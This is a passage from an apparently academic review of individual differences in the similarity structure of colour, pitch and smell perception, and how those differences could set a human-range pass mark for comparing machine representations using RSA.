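Some experiments record each person only once, for example while they watch a film. Researchers then have no repeated recordings of the same person from which to estimate λ, and may compute a ceiling as if the different people were repeated measurements of one brain. Maier and colleagues worked out how this affects four common estimators of the noise ceiling. Their analysis covers encoding models but not RSA. Encoding models predict brain activity directly, and researchers often fit them to each person separately.

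Two of the estimators apply to responses averaged over repetitions. One uses split halves with the Spearman-Brown correction, and the other subtracts an estimate of the noise variance from the total variance. Both are accurate when the repetitions come from one person under constant conditions and the recordings are long enough, though the split-half estimator also requires every repetition to be equally noisy. When the repetitions come from different people, both estimates are too low by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people.

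The other two apply to single recordings. The first correlates each recording with the average of all the others, and the second with the average of all recordings, including itself. They resemble the lower and upper bounds of the ceiling in RSA, respectively. When the recordings come from different people, both converge to values below the true ceiling as more people take part. In Maier and colleagues' simulations, the supposed upper bound was below the true ceiling with about eight or more people.

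The shortfall arises because a model fitted to one person can capture that person's deviation, which the average of other people misses. The best model of an individual would reach √λ, which is 0.71 in the careless group and 0.89 in the diverse one. The average of many other people would reach only √c, or 0.63, in both groups. Maier and colleagues note that this bias does not affect RSA, because RSA tests one prediction for everybody and √c is the correct limit for such a prediction.

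They also found that very different true ceilings can produce the same estimates. For responses averaged across people, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the estimate and 1, depending on how much the people differ. As with the careless and diverse groups, one recording per person is therefore not enough to determine how large the real differences are. Repeated recordings of the same person are an imperfect solution, because the brain may respond differently to a picture once it is familiar.

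### Differences that remain in monkeys

In some recordings, large differences between individuals remain after researchers have allowed for limited data. In *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) compared how the inferior temporal cortex of eight macaques responded to 640 images. Some neurons in different animals responded almost identically, but the match was incomplete. They then used linear regression to predict each neuron's responses in one monkey from a weighted combination of neurons in another. This explained about 60 per cent of the variance between animals, even after they extrapolated to correct for limited sampling.

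To interpret this figure, Kar and DiCarlo created artificial data from ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. In some datasets the "individuals" were identical copies, and in others they were linear or nonlinear transformations of one another, or a mixture of both. From the comparison, Kar and DiCarlo concluded that monkeys share some parts of their representations and that the rest differ in linear and nonlinear ways.

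The 60 per cent is the share of variance explained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77, but it is not an estimate of ρ. Linear regression can stretch one animal's pattern of activity to fit another's, which changes the dissimilarities between images. It could therefore predict one monkey's neural responses well from another's even if their dissimilarity matrices were rather different. Conversely, it could predict poorly if the responses differed nonlinearly, even if the order of the dissimilarities was the same. Estimating ρ for these animals would require comparing their dissimilarity matrices directly and measuring how reliable each one is.

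## How much people differ in the similarity structure of colour

Estimating ρ for colour requires complete dissimilarity matrices from many people, with each person measured at least twice. Each of the main studies of human colour judgements provides only part of this data.

The most direct evidence that people's colour structures really differ comes from Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*. Participants judged the relative similarity of 58 colours, three at a time. Zimnicki and Rogers used each person's answers to place the colours in a separate three-dimensional space for that person, where colours the person found similar lie close together. Each space has only 174 coordinates, so it can be estimated from a sample of the possible triads, and it gives distances for all 1,653 pairs of colours, including pairs the person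 never compared.

Each person's own space predicted their held-out judgements better than other participants' spaces did, as expected if people have stable individual structures. The personal spaces also predicted better than CIELAB, the standard colour space called LAB above. The comparison with CIELAB is weaker evidence of personal differences, because CIELAB may describe everybody imperfectly, and an average of the other participants' spaces might also have predicted better than it did.

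Zimnicki and Rogers published these findings as a conference abstract, which reports p-values (below 0.0001 for the comparison with other participants) but not the number of participants or the size of the advantage. With enough judgements, even a tiny advantage can produce a very small p-value, so the study shows that people have real deviations of their own but not how large they are.

The personal spaces also fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one in which the colours formed a more continuous range. If the clusters are real, the average of all the spaces may not match any one person's. Suppose the true correlation is 0.90 between two people in the same cluster and 0.70 between people in different clusters, and that the clusters are large and equal in size. The centre of one cluster would correlate at 0.95 with its own members and 0.74 with the others,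 or 0.84 on average. The average of both clusters would correlate at 0.89 with everyone. A machine halfway between the clusters would therefore score higher than one that matched the centre of either cluster, even if no person had the halfway structure.

The clusters may instead reflect two ways of doing the task. Someone who judges partly by name, rating two shades as similar because both are called green, would produce a more categorical space than someone who ignores names, even if both people see the colours identically. Held-out judgements cannot rule this out.

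Colour names alone can supply much of the similarity structure of colour. *Shared cognitive representations of perceptual and semantic structures of basic colors* (Moore, Romney and Hsia, 2000) reports similarity judgements of eight colours and of their names by 41 Mandarin-speaking women in Taiwan and 35 English-speaking women in the United States. The structure of the names resembled that of the colours, and the two language groups had similar structures. The study also found "robust and reliable individual differences".

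### Typical and colour-blind groups

In *Is my “red” your “red”?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared different groups of people using ratings of 93 colours. They used unsupervised alignment, which matches colours without using their names.

They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical colour vision, aligned the groups' structures, and repeated this with 20 random samples. They did the same with colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red-green deficiencies, and then compared typical groups with colour-blind groups. The table gives the percentage of colours whose correct match was the most probable, or among the three or five most probable. The correlations come from one example of each comparison.

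| Groups compared | First choice | Top three | Top five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51 | 83 | 94 | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 | 0.91 |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | |

Two groups with typical colour vision matched only half the colours exactly, although the right colour was nearly always among the five best candidates. Colour-blind groups matched each other about as well, so they share a structure of their own. Matching between typical and colour-blind groups was close to chance. Kawakita and colleagues think this is probably because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind structure, a local difference that leaves much of the overall pattern intact. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since groups of the same size aligned well with others of their own kind. Including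 colour-blind people in the reference population would therefore widen the human range, but this doesn't settle whether to include them.

These results show little about the spread between individuals. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs (a figure that includes each colour paired with itself), so nobody had a complete matrix. A group of 128 supplied at most about five ratings per pair. If k different people rate each pair and the researchers average their ratings, two such groups will correlate at:

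kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With five ratings per pair, a person-to-person correlation (c) of 0.60 would produce the correlation of 0.88 between typical groups. If all 128 people had rated every pair, a c of 0.06 would have been enough. The 0.60 is only an illustration, because Kawakita and colleagues did not just average the ratings. They fitted a 20-dimensional space to each group's data, which smooths out some of the noise, so the real c could be lower. Even an exact value of c would reflect both noise and real differences between people.

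*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) says that methods of this kind have shown that models of colour space are "largely preserved across subjects". Kawakita and colleagues' data support this for groups of 128 people, but they say they did not address the match between individuals. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* raises a separate objection to inferring shared experience from matching structures.

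### Local differences in hue

Studies of hue scaling do measure individuals repeatedly. In this task, people describe a colour as a mixture of red, green, blue and yellow, so an orange might be 50 per cent red and 50 per cent yellow. In *Fundamentally different representations of color and motion revealed by individual differences*, Emery, Volbrecht and colleagues (2023) had 46 people describe 36 hues four times each, and converted the answers into positions on a circle with red at 0 degrees, blue at 90, green at 180 and yellow at 270. A colour described as half red and half blue would lie at 45 degrees.

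One person's repeated answers had a standard deviation of about 5 degrees. The spread between people was 2.8 times as large, or roughly 14 degrees, about a sixth of the way from red to blue. This comparison separates real differences from noise, at least from the noise within the experiment.

It is less clear how much of the spread is stable. If single answers vary by 5 degrees and people's averages by 14, noise should make up only about 3 per cent of the variance in averages of four answers, which implies a reliability of about 0.97. Yet Emery and colleagues report a test-retest correlation of 0.52 and a split-half correlation of 0.63. Both are rank correlations, so a few people with extreme answers could have raised the standard deviation without a corresponding rise in the correlations. The value of ρ depends on which of these estimates of reliability is closer to the truth.

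The pattern of the differences is clearer than their size. Emery and colleagues found that people's deviations were correlated only for neighbouring hues. A person who saw one orange as unusually red would probably see the next orange that way too, but this did not help predict how they saw purple. This conflicts with the traditional theory, in which every hue is a combination of a red-green signal and a blue-yellow signal. On that theory, someone with an unusually strong red signal should see both oranges and purples as redder than other people do.

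They then used factor analysis, which identifies a small number of underlying influences that could explain which answers vary together. They found nine factors, each limited to a narrow range of hues, which together accounted for 76 per cent of the variance. Earlier studies with fewer people had found similar factors. Most of the nine factors were more closely related to the boundaries between colour categories than to the purest examples of each colour. When 48 other people described the direction of moving dots in a similar way, the same analysis produced three broad factors, so the narrowness of the hue factors is probably not a product of the method.

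A correlation between two people's colour dissimilarities measures how much they differ overall, but not which colours they see differently or in what direction. Suppose one person places red, blue, green, yellow and orange on a circle at 0, 90, 180, 270 and 315 degrees, and the dissimilarity of two colours is the angle between them. A second person sees orange as redder and places it at 329 degrees. This changes orange's distance from each of the other four colours by 14 degrees but does not affect the other six distances. The two people's dissimilarity matrices correlate at 0.98.

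Suppose a machine has the first person's matrix, except that red and green are 152 degrees apart instead of 180. Its correlation with the first person is 0.99, so it appears more similar to that person than the second person does. But no rearrangement of hues around the circle could produce its matrix, because red has moved closer to green while staying the same distance from blue, yellow and orange. If the pass mark were based on correlation alone, the machine could pass while the second person failed, although only the second person differs from the first in a way that people are known to differ.

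### The effect of the task

Some of the difference between people in hue scaling comes from the task. Matera, Emery and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of two methods of hue scaling*, had the same 28 people judge colours using percentages and using a dial. The dial had red, blue, green and yellow marked around its edge, and people turned a needle to show how similar a colour was to the two nearest labels. They were about equally consistent with themselves on both tasks but differed more from one another when they used percentages.

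The same people judged the same hues with both methods, so how the colours look cannot explain the extra spread. Matera and colleagues found that percentages encouraged people to exaggerate the main component of a colour. For example, many described one bluish hue as almost 100 per cent blue but gave more varied answers with the dial. They suggest that this tendency towards categories may come from the task rather than from perception. The task could also explain the more categorical of Zimnicki and Rogers' two clusters, although their participants did not use percentages.

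Much of the variation between people remained when the task changed. On both tasks, the spread between people was about twice the spread within a person, and the differences again appeared to come from many narrow factors. For hues running from blue through green and yellow to red, people's answers on the two tasks correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for purples, even though people were no less consistent within each task, so a person's deviation for purple depended on which task they did.

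Even the dial measures the similarity of two colours only indirectly, because people compare a colour with a word. Two people who see a shade identically may place it differently if they disagree, as people often do, about what counts as pure red. In *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* (Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues, 2025), 18 English speakers chose the purest example of each basic hue and, in a separate task, named a wide range of colours. In both tasks, answers varied more between people than within the same person. But except for yellow, people's choice of a pure colour was only weakly related to where they drew the boundaries between names. The two kinds of difference seem to have different causes, and a task with labels may pick up both. Ratings of unlabelled pairs avoid part of this problem, though people may still think of the names.

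### Noise in children's ratings

People of different ages may also differ in how carefully they answer. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes how Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues compared Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. Participants rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale, using a touch-screen task designed for young children. About half of the three-year-olds completed it and gave reliable answers. Moriguchi and colleagues found similar structures across ages and cultures, but ratings of some pairs changed with age, which they took as a sign of subtle changes in colour experience.

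Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, showed that noise alone could produce the changes with age in children's colour similarity judgments. They simulated each child by picking an adult at random and adding noise to that adult's ratings. The share of ratings they replaced with random answers fell from 20 per cent for three-year-olds to 5 per cent for twelve-year-olds, and they added further variation that also shrank with age. The simulated children reproduced the age trends in the real data, even though their underlying similarity structures came from adults.

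Noise can do this because a rating scale has ends. Suppose everyone would give a pair a 1 if they paid attention, and that random answers are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. With 20 per cent random answers, the average rating is 1.30, and with 5 per cent it is 1.08. Errors can only push a rating of 1 upwards, so the pair's similarity would seem to change with age. Testing more children would not remove the difference. The earlier calculation for separating noise from real deviations assumes that noise is unrelated to those deviations, but near the ends of a scale the errors depend on the rating itself.

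Moriguchi and colleagues' main finding, that children's similarity structure resembles adults', is safer because this kind of noise would tend to make children look less like adults. But the differences between ages cannot be used to set the human range. Even within one age group, adults could appear to differ in similarity structure only because some answer more carefully than others.

Bosten and Franklin also question what similarity ratings measure. Simple signals from early vision explain the ratings well, and a change at any stage from the eye to the cortex could alter them. They add that the approach is not new. Paramei and Cavonius reconstructed the colour spaces of people with normal and abnormal colour vision in 1999, and in 2004 Paramei and other colleagues studied individual variation in twins.

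### The size of the colour range

None of the recent studies reports a true person-to-person correlation for colour, but Emery and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for hue. As before, let the dissimilarity of two hues be the angle between them. Across all pairs of 36 evenly spaced hues, these angles have a variance of about 2,560, which represents the shared structure. If each hue deviates independently by 14 degrees from one person to another, the angle between two hues has an added variance of 2 × 14², or 392. This gives:

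ρ ≈ 2,560 / (2,560 + 392) = 0.87

If only half of the variance between people is stable, as the test-retest correlation suggests, the estimate rises to 0.93. Both values are high because everyone agrees on the overall circle, with red far from green and blue far from yellow, and differences of 14 degrees are small by comparison.

The result depends heavily on the choice of colours. For ten hues in the quarter-circle between red and yellow, the angles have a variance of only about 490, and the same calculation gives a ρ of 0.56. This figure is crude, partly because neighbouring hues tend to shift together, which would raise ρ, but people whose similarity structures look almost identical across the whole circle may still differ considerably within a small part of it. Researchers therefore cannot apply a limit derived from widely spaced colours to subtle shades, and no single number describes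 the human range for colour.

These estimates also leave out most of colour, because the hues in Emery and colleagues' experiment all had the same brightness and contrast with the background. A fuller estimate would need repeated ratings of pairs that also vary in lightness and saturation, from a large sample of people using calibrated screens. Calibration matters because online participants, such as Kawakita and colleagues', may see physically different colours.

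The main obstacle is time. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals on 93 colours would take more than 4,000 judgements per person, and they plan to collect such data. Repeating the whole set to measure reliability would bring the total to about 8,000, which would take about 11 hours at five seconds per judgement. Nine colours form only 36 pairs, which a person can judge several times in one session. *A neuroimaging dataset during sequential color qualia similarity judgments* contains brain recordings from 35 people who judged pairs from nine colours, and a test of how well each person could tell colours apart. But nine widely spaced colours mostly capture the coarse structure on which people agree. Zimnicki and Rogers' triads may be a better compromise, since they cover 58 colours and yield a separate space for each person. Estimating the human range from them would require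 knowing how accurately each person's space predicts that person's judgements and other people's.

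## How much people differ in the similarity structure of pitch and smell

The colour studies treat everyone's colours as the same kind of map, on which people place some hues differently. With pitch, the shape of the map itself can differ between listeners. Smell stands out mainly for the size of the differences, since two people's odour structures seem to share only about half of their stable variance.

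### From a line to a helix

Pitch can be mapped as a straight line from low to high, like the notes on a piano. Shepard (1982) argued in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch* that a line explains why notes of similar frequency sound alike, but not why notes at certain musical intervals sound more alike than their distance on the line predicts. The best-known of these intervals is the octave, a doubling of frequency. When a man and a child sing a tune an octave apart, many listeners hear the same notes.

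*Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) explains the usual solution, which is to give pitch two dimensions. Pitch height follows frequency, and pitch class is a note's identity within the octave, such as C or F sharp. Together they form a helix in which each full turn is an octave and every C lies directly above the C an octave lower.

Suppose the helix is 12 units wide and rises 10 units per octave. C and the F sharp above it are half a turn apart, 12 units across and 5 up, so the distance between them is √(12² + 5²), or 13. The next C is a full turn from the first, 10 units straight up. The table compares a listener who has this structure with one who hears only height, measured in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano.

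| Distance from C | Height only | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| F sharp above | 6 | 13.0 |
| C one octave above | 12 | 10.0 |
| F sharp above that C | 18 | 19.2 |
| C two octaves above | 24 | 20.0 |

The helix listener finds C more similar to the next C than to the F sharp between them, and the height listener finds the opposite. Despite this disagreement, their dissimilarity matrices correlate at 0.84 over all 300 pairs of the 25 notes in two octaves, because both listeners find neighbouring notes similar and distant notes different. That is higher than the correlation of 0.76 between A and C in the colour example.

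### Differences in kind

Some listeners may really lack the helix. Sridhar and Lostanlen (2020) note in *Helicality* that octave equivalence, the perceived similarity of notes an octave apart, underlies music theories around the world but is "not universally shared across listeners". Emery and colleagues' method could not have revealed a comparable difference for colour, because it converted everyone's answers into positions on a circle.

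A group can have a high ρ even if its members have two different similarity structures. Suppose half of a large group heard pitch as a line, the other half heard it as the helix above, and everyone answered with perfect consistency. The average correlation between two people would be 0.92, which would look like close agreement even though the two halves disagreed about whether notes an octave apart sound similar. The group average would not describe anyone in the group, as with the two clusters of colour spaces.

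Researchers can detect such a split by checking, for each listener, whether C is closer to the next C than to F sharp. Helicality, a more general measure by Sridhar and Lostanlen, quantifies how well a set of points in three dimensions fits an ideal helix. They designed it for audio data, but researchers could also apply it to a map made from one person's ratings.

Such maps need checking against the ratings. Giordano warns in *Beware of circles* that popular versions of multidimensional scaling, the technique that turns dissimilarities into a map, can produce a circle or sphere even when the data contain none. The software could therefore produce a pitch circle that isn't in a listener's ratings.

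The difference between a line and a helix may also be one of degree. Marjieh, Griffiths and Jacoby (2025) trace the various geometries of pitch to composite representations in *Composite Representations Lead to Multiple Geometrical Approximations to the Structure of Musical Pitch*. If listeners combine height and pitch class in different proportions, a line is the case in which pitch class has no weight. Narrowing the helix from 12 units wide to 6 would put F sharp 7.8 units from C and leave the next C 10 units away, so F sharp would become the closer note. A gradual change in the proportions can thus reverse which notes a person finds more alike. On this view, the human range for pitch would be the range of proportions found among people, and a machine's proportions would have to fall within it.

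### Task, training and exposure

Shepard linked the special intervals to tones that listeners interpret musically. The same person's ratings might therefore form a line when they compare isolated beeps and a helix when they compare notes that seem to belong to a tune. If so, two people's ratings may differ only because they interpreted the sounds differently. To show a lasting difference between them, researchers would need to test both people with and without a musical context.

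Musical experience probably matters too. Cariani (2019) argues that culture and nature both shape scales and tunings, partly through the voices and instruments people use. The intervals in these scales and tunings determine the geometry of the pitch space, so people who grew up with different music may have learned different structures.

Part of the helix is present in the sounds themselves. Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch*, measured which frequency bands in recordings of single notes grow louder and quieter together, then placed strongly correlated bands close together on a map. The result resembled a helix with one turn per octave. English speech also produced a circular shape, but urban noise did not. Listeners could therefore learn octave equivalence from voices and instruments. But nearly everyone hears speech, so if octave equivalence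 is not universal, hearing these regularities is probably not enough to produce it.

### A difference that distances do not capture

Listeners can also differ in a way that leaves every dissimilarity unchanged. Computers can generate tones with a clear pitch class but an ambiguous height, so that a listener recognises a D but can't tell which octave it is in. D and G sharp lie opposite each other on the pitch-class circle, and either could be the higher. Acoustics Today (2010) reports that some people hear D followed by G sharp as rising and others hear it as falling. When G sharp comes first, the first group hears the pair as falling and the second hears it as rising. The orientation of the circle relative to height "varied strikingly across listeners".

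Turning a circle does not change the distances between its points. So if people judge these tones only by their distance around the circle, a listener who hears D to G sharp as rising and one who hears it as falling will have identical dissimilarity matrices, with a correlation of 1. A structuralist can include "higher than" among the relations that fix an experience's character, and would then count the two listeners' structures as different. But RSA compares only dissimilarities, so a machine could match a person perfectly on this test and still hear every such pair in the opposite direction.

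### Why smell should vary

Human smell relies on about 400 types of receptor, compared with three for normal colour vision. Each person has a potentially unique subset of the 400, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Olfactory Fingerprint Points to Personal Sense of Smell*. Ravia, Snitz and colleagues put the difference in receptors between people at about 30 per cent in *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers*.

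Smell-receptor genes have unusually many variants that do not work, and losing one receptor can change how strong or pleasant a smell seems. *Is It Possible to Predict the Odor of a Molecule* describes the inability to smell a particular substance as more the rule than the exception. In *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, which analysed data from New York, ratings of the intensity of androstenone, a much-studied substance, varied more at high concentration than any other ratings. But the same study cites estimates that genes explain only about 20 per cent of the variability in perception, so receptors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

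Each genetic effect appears to be limited to a single odour. A genome-wide study from Leipzig, described in idw's *How do our genes influence our sense of smell?* (2025), found no gene region that influenced more than one odour. In a set of 28 odours, a change in how one smells affects 27 of the 378 pairs, or 7 per cent. Changes in five odours affect 125 pairs, or a third. Many small genetic differences could therefore add up to a large difference in overall structure.

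### Olfactory fingerprints

The best evidence about individual odour structures comes from a study that Secundo, Snitz and colleagues published in 2015. *Method And System For Determining Olfactory Perception Signature*, a 2019 patent application by Sobel, Secundo and colleagues, describes it in detail. The study began with 89 people, who smelled 28 odours ranging from strawberry to manure and rated each on 54 descriptors, such as coconut and pleasantness. For each person, the researchers calculated the distance between every two odours as the root-mean-square difference between their ratings across the descriptors. Each person's 378 distances, which the researchers call an olfactory fingerprint, form a dissimilarity matrix.

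They chose this indirect method to save time. Rating all the pairs directly would have required 756 presentations, and with 40 seconds between smells that would have taken more than eight hours.

The method works even when people apply words differently. In an example from the patent application, one person grew up with real coconuts and another knows coconut only from chocolate bars. The first person rates three odours 47, 49 and 4 for coconut, and the second rates them 21, 19 and 100. They disagree about which odour smells most of coconut, but both find the first two odours alike and the third different. The distances between their ratings are 2, 43 and 45 for the first person and 2, 79 and 81 for the second, which correlate at almost exactly 1. The same ratings could also come from two people who experience the odours differently, and the fingerprint would not reveal that difference.

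Across all 89 people, the average correlation between two people's fingerprints was 0.30. This is c, which includes noise. Sobel and colleagues measured people's consistency with themselves by comparing fingerprints made from two random halves of the descriptors, and by retesting 23 people after 10 to 30 days. For each method, dividing the correlation between people by the correlation within a person gives an estimate of ρ.

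| Fingerprints compared | Same person | Different people | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the descriptors, same session | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Two sessions, 10 to 30 days apart | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The estimates differ because a temporary state such as hunger affects both halves of a single session and so counts as a real difference between people, but in a retest weeks later it counts as noise. This makes 0.53 the better estimate of how much people differ in the long run, though it is imprecise. With 23 people, λ could plausibly lie between 0.52 and 0.64, which puts ρ between about 0.48 and 0.60.

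People's odour structures may be stable over weeks despite the lower consistency between sessions. In the New York data, a person's answers varied no more between tests months apart than between tests minutes apart, which suggests that most of the variation arises within minutes or seconds. The New York study examined ratings of odours, not the distances between them, but if the same holds for fingerprints, smelling the odours again after an hour would reduce the correlation about as much as waiting a month. Researchers could then estimate λ from two rounds of smelling on the same day, provided people did not repeat their answers from memory.

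### Practice and stable habits

Another 18 people gave fingerprints in five sessions over 14 to 30 days, using 22 odours and 23 descriptors. The first and second fingerprints correlated at 0.58, the second and third at 0.66, and the fourth and fifth at 0.69. People apparently became more consistent with practice, which should also raise the correlation between people. The reliability and the correlation between people therefore have to come from equally practised participants. If ρ is 0.53, a λ of 0.69 should produce a c of about 0.37. Dividing the earlier correlation between people by 0.69 would wrongly give a ρ of 0.45.

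The correlation between the first fingerprint and later ones fell from 0.58 in the second session to 0.49 in the fifth. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so Sobel and colleagues conclude that the correlation did not change. But with only 18 people, the test could easily have missed a real decline, so practice may have altered the similarity structures as well as reducing the noise.

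Repetition cannot remove stable habits in how people use descriptors. Fingerprints based on random halves of the descriptors agree, so they do not depend on a few idiosyncratic words, but a more general habit could affect both halves. A link with something unrelated to ratings would be better evidence that the fingerprints reflect more than such habits. Sobel and colleagues report a link with HLA, a set of immune-system genes used to match organ donors. To test whether fingerprints carry genetic information even though they fluctuate over time, they collected fingerprints from 130 more people, using 11 odours. People with closely matching HLA genes had more similar fingerprints. This suggests that the fingerprints partly reflect biology, but only 65 of the 16,770 comparisons involved a close match. The evidence was also weaker when the researchers compared fingerprints by correlation (p <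 0.03) than by Euclidean distance (p < 0.0015).

### What uniqueness shows

The study became known for showing that everyone has a unique sense of smell. Sobel and colleagues calculated from a single session's data that a fingerprint could single out one person in about two million. The figure fell to one in about three hundred after a few weeks. Neither figure measures how much people differ, because identifying someone depends on the size of the differences relative to noise. Very small differences would be enough if the measurements were precise enough.

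The researchers contrast these individual fingerprints with broad agreement about what odours are like. A person's ratings of pleasantness, for example, correlated at 0.73 with the group average. The 0.30 for fingerprints, however, is a correlation between two individuals. Squaring 0.73 gives about 0.53 for the correlation between two people's pleasantness ratings. People therefore agree more about pleasantness than about the whole similarity structure, but the gap is smaller than the difference between 0.73 and 0.30.

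The 89 people were mostly young adults, with an average age of about 26. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* notes that odour perception changes with age, gender and culture. Fingerprints from a more varied population might therefore differ more.

Fingerprint studies are not always comparable, because they use "fingerprint" in more than one sense. *An olfactory self-test effectively screens for COVID-19* describes a version that records how far a person's use of each descriptor departs from the group's average. Unlike the distance-based fingerprint, this version does not measure similarity structure. It would clearly separate the two people who disagreed about coconut, even though their distance-based fingerprints are almost identical.

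### Predictable averages

Models can successfully predict how similar two odours smell, even though people differ greatly. Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, asked 139 people to rate the similarity of pairs of odour mixtures. They described each mixture by a list of chemical features, treated the lists as vectors, and measured the angle between them. With 21 selected features, predicted and rated similarity correlated at 0.85 on pairs they had held back for testing. Ravia and colleagues adapted the model to mixtures whose ingredients differ in strength, and obtained a correlation of 0.76 on new mixtures.

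Both teams predicted ratings averaged over people, and an average can be predictable even when individuals disagree. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.30, the average of 24 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.91. A perfect model of what people share would then correlate at 0.95 with that average, but at only 0.55 with a typical individual's ratings. Predicting the average well therefore does not show that the human range for smell is narrow.

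Snitz and colleagues had people repeat the ratings on a second day, but used the repeats mainly for quality control. In one dataset, they excluded about 5 per cent of ratings because the two answers differed by more than 70 points out of 100. They also excluded three people who rated identical mixtures as unusually dissimilar. These exclusions are sensible when the aim is to predict an average, but they would distort an estimate of how much people differ if the excluded ratings included real differences between people.

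The choice of pairs affects these correlations, as it does for colour. Some pairs compared a mixture with itself, which makes their similarity easy to predict. On one dataset, the model of Snitz and colleagues reached 0.78 with these pairs included and 0.52 on mixtures with no ingredients in common. *Perceptual metrics for odorants* raises the more basic objection that a tiny change in a molecule can greatly alter its smell, so similar chemistry does not guarantee similar perception.

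Larger datasets of individual odour ratings exist. In *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, Keller and Vosshall (2016) had 55 people describe 480 molecules, and researchers could turn such ratings into distances as in the fingerprint study. *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* covers 1,227 people, but each smelled only about ten of the odours. Ten odours form 45 of the 2,701 possible pairs, which is enough to compare people who smelled the same ten but not to reconstruct anyone's full similarity structure.

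### Comparing the senses

The table compares the figures for smell with the rough estimates for hue. Its last column shows √ρ, the correlation a typical person's structure would have with the shared structure if there were no noise.

| Items | Estimated ρ | √ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hues around the whole circle | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Ten hues between red and yellow | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 28 varied odours | 0.53 | 0.73 |

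The choice of items matters as much here as the choice of sense. People appear to differ much more in smell than in colour, but the estimate for smell is close to the one for ten similar hues. The 28 odours include banana, garlic and burnt rubber, which suggests a broad range, but nobody knows how much of the space of possible smells they cover. The methods also differ, since the smell figure comes from distances between descriptor ratings, with a retest weeks later, while the hue figures come from a simplified calculation based on how far people's placements of each hue differ.

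Ravia and colleagues argue that smell may not vary more between people than colour vision does. They tested 24 people on a pair of olfactory metamers, mixtures that smell the same despite having no ingredients in common. Only three could reliably tell them apart. The researchers consider this similar to the variation among people in colour matching, where the standard deviation is 5 to 15 per cent. However, the share of people who can distinguish one pair is a different quantity from the spread of colour matches. With only 24 people, the true share could also plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. The researchers had chosen this pair because an earlier group could not tell the mixtures apart, so pairs chosen at random might divide people more.

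Even a reliable result about metamers would be weak evidence about the wider similarity structure. Two people may both fail to distinguish a pair of mixtures and still disagree about whether the mixtures resemble rose or leather. In one of Ravia and colleagues' experiments, the smallest difference that people could detect also varied twelvefold, from 0.0125 to 0.15 radians on the study's chemical scale.

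The data therefore support comparisons within each sense more firmly than comparisons between them. The fingerprint study shows that people's odour structures resemble their own earlier ones more than they resemble other people's, and by how much. Emery and colleagues' data show something similar for how people place hues. The pitch evidence shows that people can differ in kind, but gives no estimate of ρ. A direct comparison between the senses would require the same people to judge pairs of colours, tones and odours on the same scale, at least twice, with items in each sense spaced by a similar number of just-noticeable differences.

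If such a study confirmed that people differ more in smell, a pass mark based on the human range would be looser for smell than for colour. Suppose a machine passes when its structure correlates with people's as strongly as theirs correlate with one another (ρ), after correction for noise. If the machine's errors are unrelated to people's own deviations, its structure must then correlate with the shared structure at √ρ or more. On the figures above, a machine with a correlation of 0.80 would pass for the 28 odours and fail for the full circle of hues. But the pass mark would be looser only because people's odour structures differ more, and nothing in these studies suggests that sharing an experience of a smell requires less similarity than sharing an experience of a colour.

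## Choosing the reference population and the pass mark

A true person-to-person correlation (ρ) of 0.87 for hue or 0.53 for smell describes how much people differ. To set a pass mark for machines, researchers must also decide whose differences count, which people a machine has to resemble, and what statistical result shows that it is close enough. The examples below express the difference between two structures as 1 minus their noise-corrected correlation, so 0 means a perfect match.

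### Whose differences count

Researchers could use only people with typical perception, such as those who pass a standard colour-vision test. This gives a narrow limit and fits what most people mean by "how red looks". They could also include everyone, because a colour-blind person's experience is as human as anybody else's. Or they could match people to the machine by training or culture, for example by comparing a model trained on Western music with listeners who grew up with that music.

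Matching the human group to the machine's training seems fair if training changes similarity structures, but researchers could then try several groups and report the best fit. If a machine that ought to fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing against any one group, and these chances are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing against at least one of ten groups. Researchers should therefore choose the group before they see the results.

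The reason for leaving out colour-blind people must be that their experience of colour seems to differ in character from other people's, since a rare but trivial peculiarity would not disqualify anyone. But the limit was supposed to tell us which differences in structure are large enough to go with a difference in character, so excluding colour-blind people means answering that question before setting the limit. Including them also presupposes an answer, because it assumes that they and other people can share an experience despite the gap between them. Kawakita and colleagues found that colour-blind groups matched one another but not typical groups, which shows that the gap exists but leaves open which side of the limit it belongs on.

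A separate test of how well people tell colours apart would keep researchers from excluding people because of their similarity ratings. Researchers would still have to argue that failing the test matters for how colours look. For smell, there may be no obvious typical group, since most people cannot smell at least one substance.

The choice of reference population can have a large effect on the limit. Suppose researchers set the limit at the 95th percentile of the differences between pairs of people, so that 5 per cent of pairs lie beyond it. Suppose also that differences are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 for pairs of typical people, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for pairs that include an atypical person. If a share p of the sample is atypical, the share of pairs that include an atypical person is 1 − (1 − p)².

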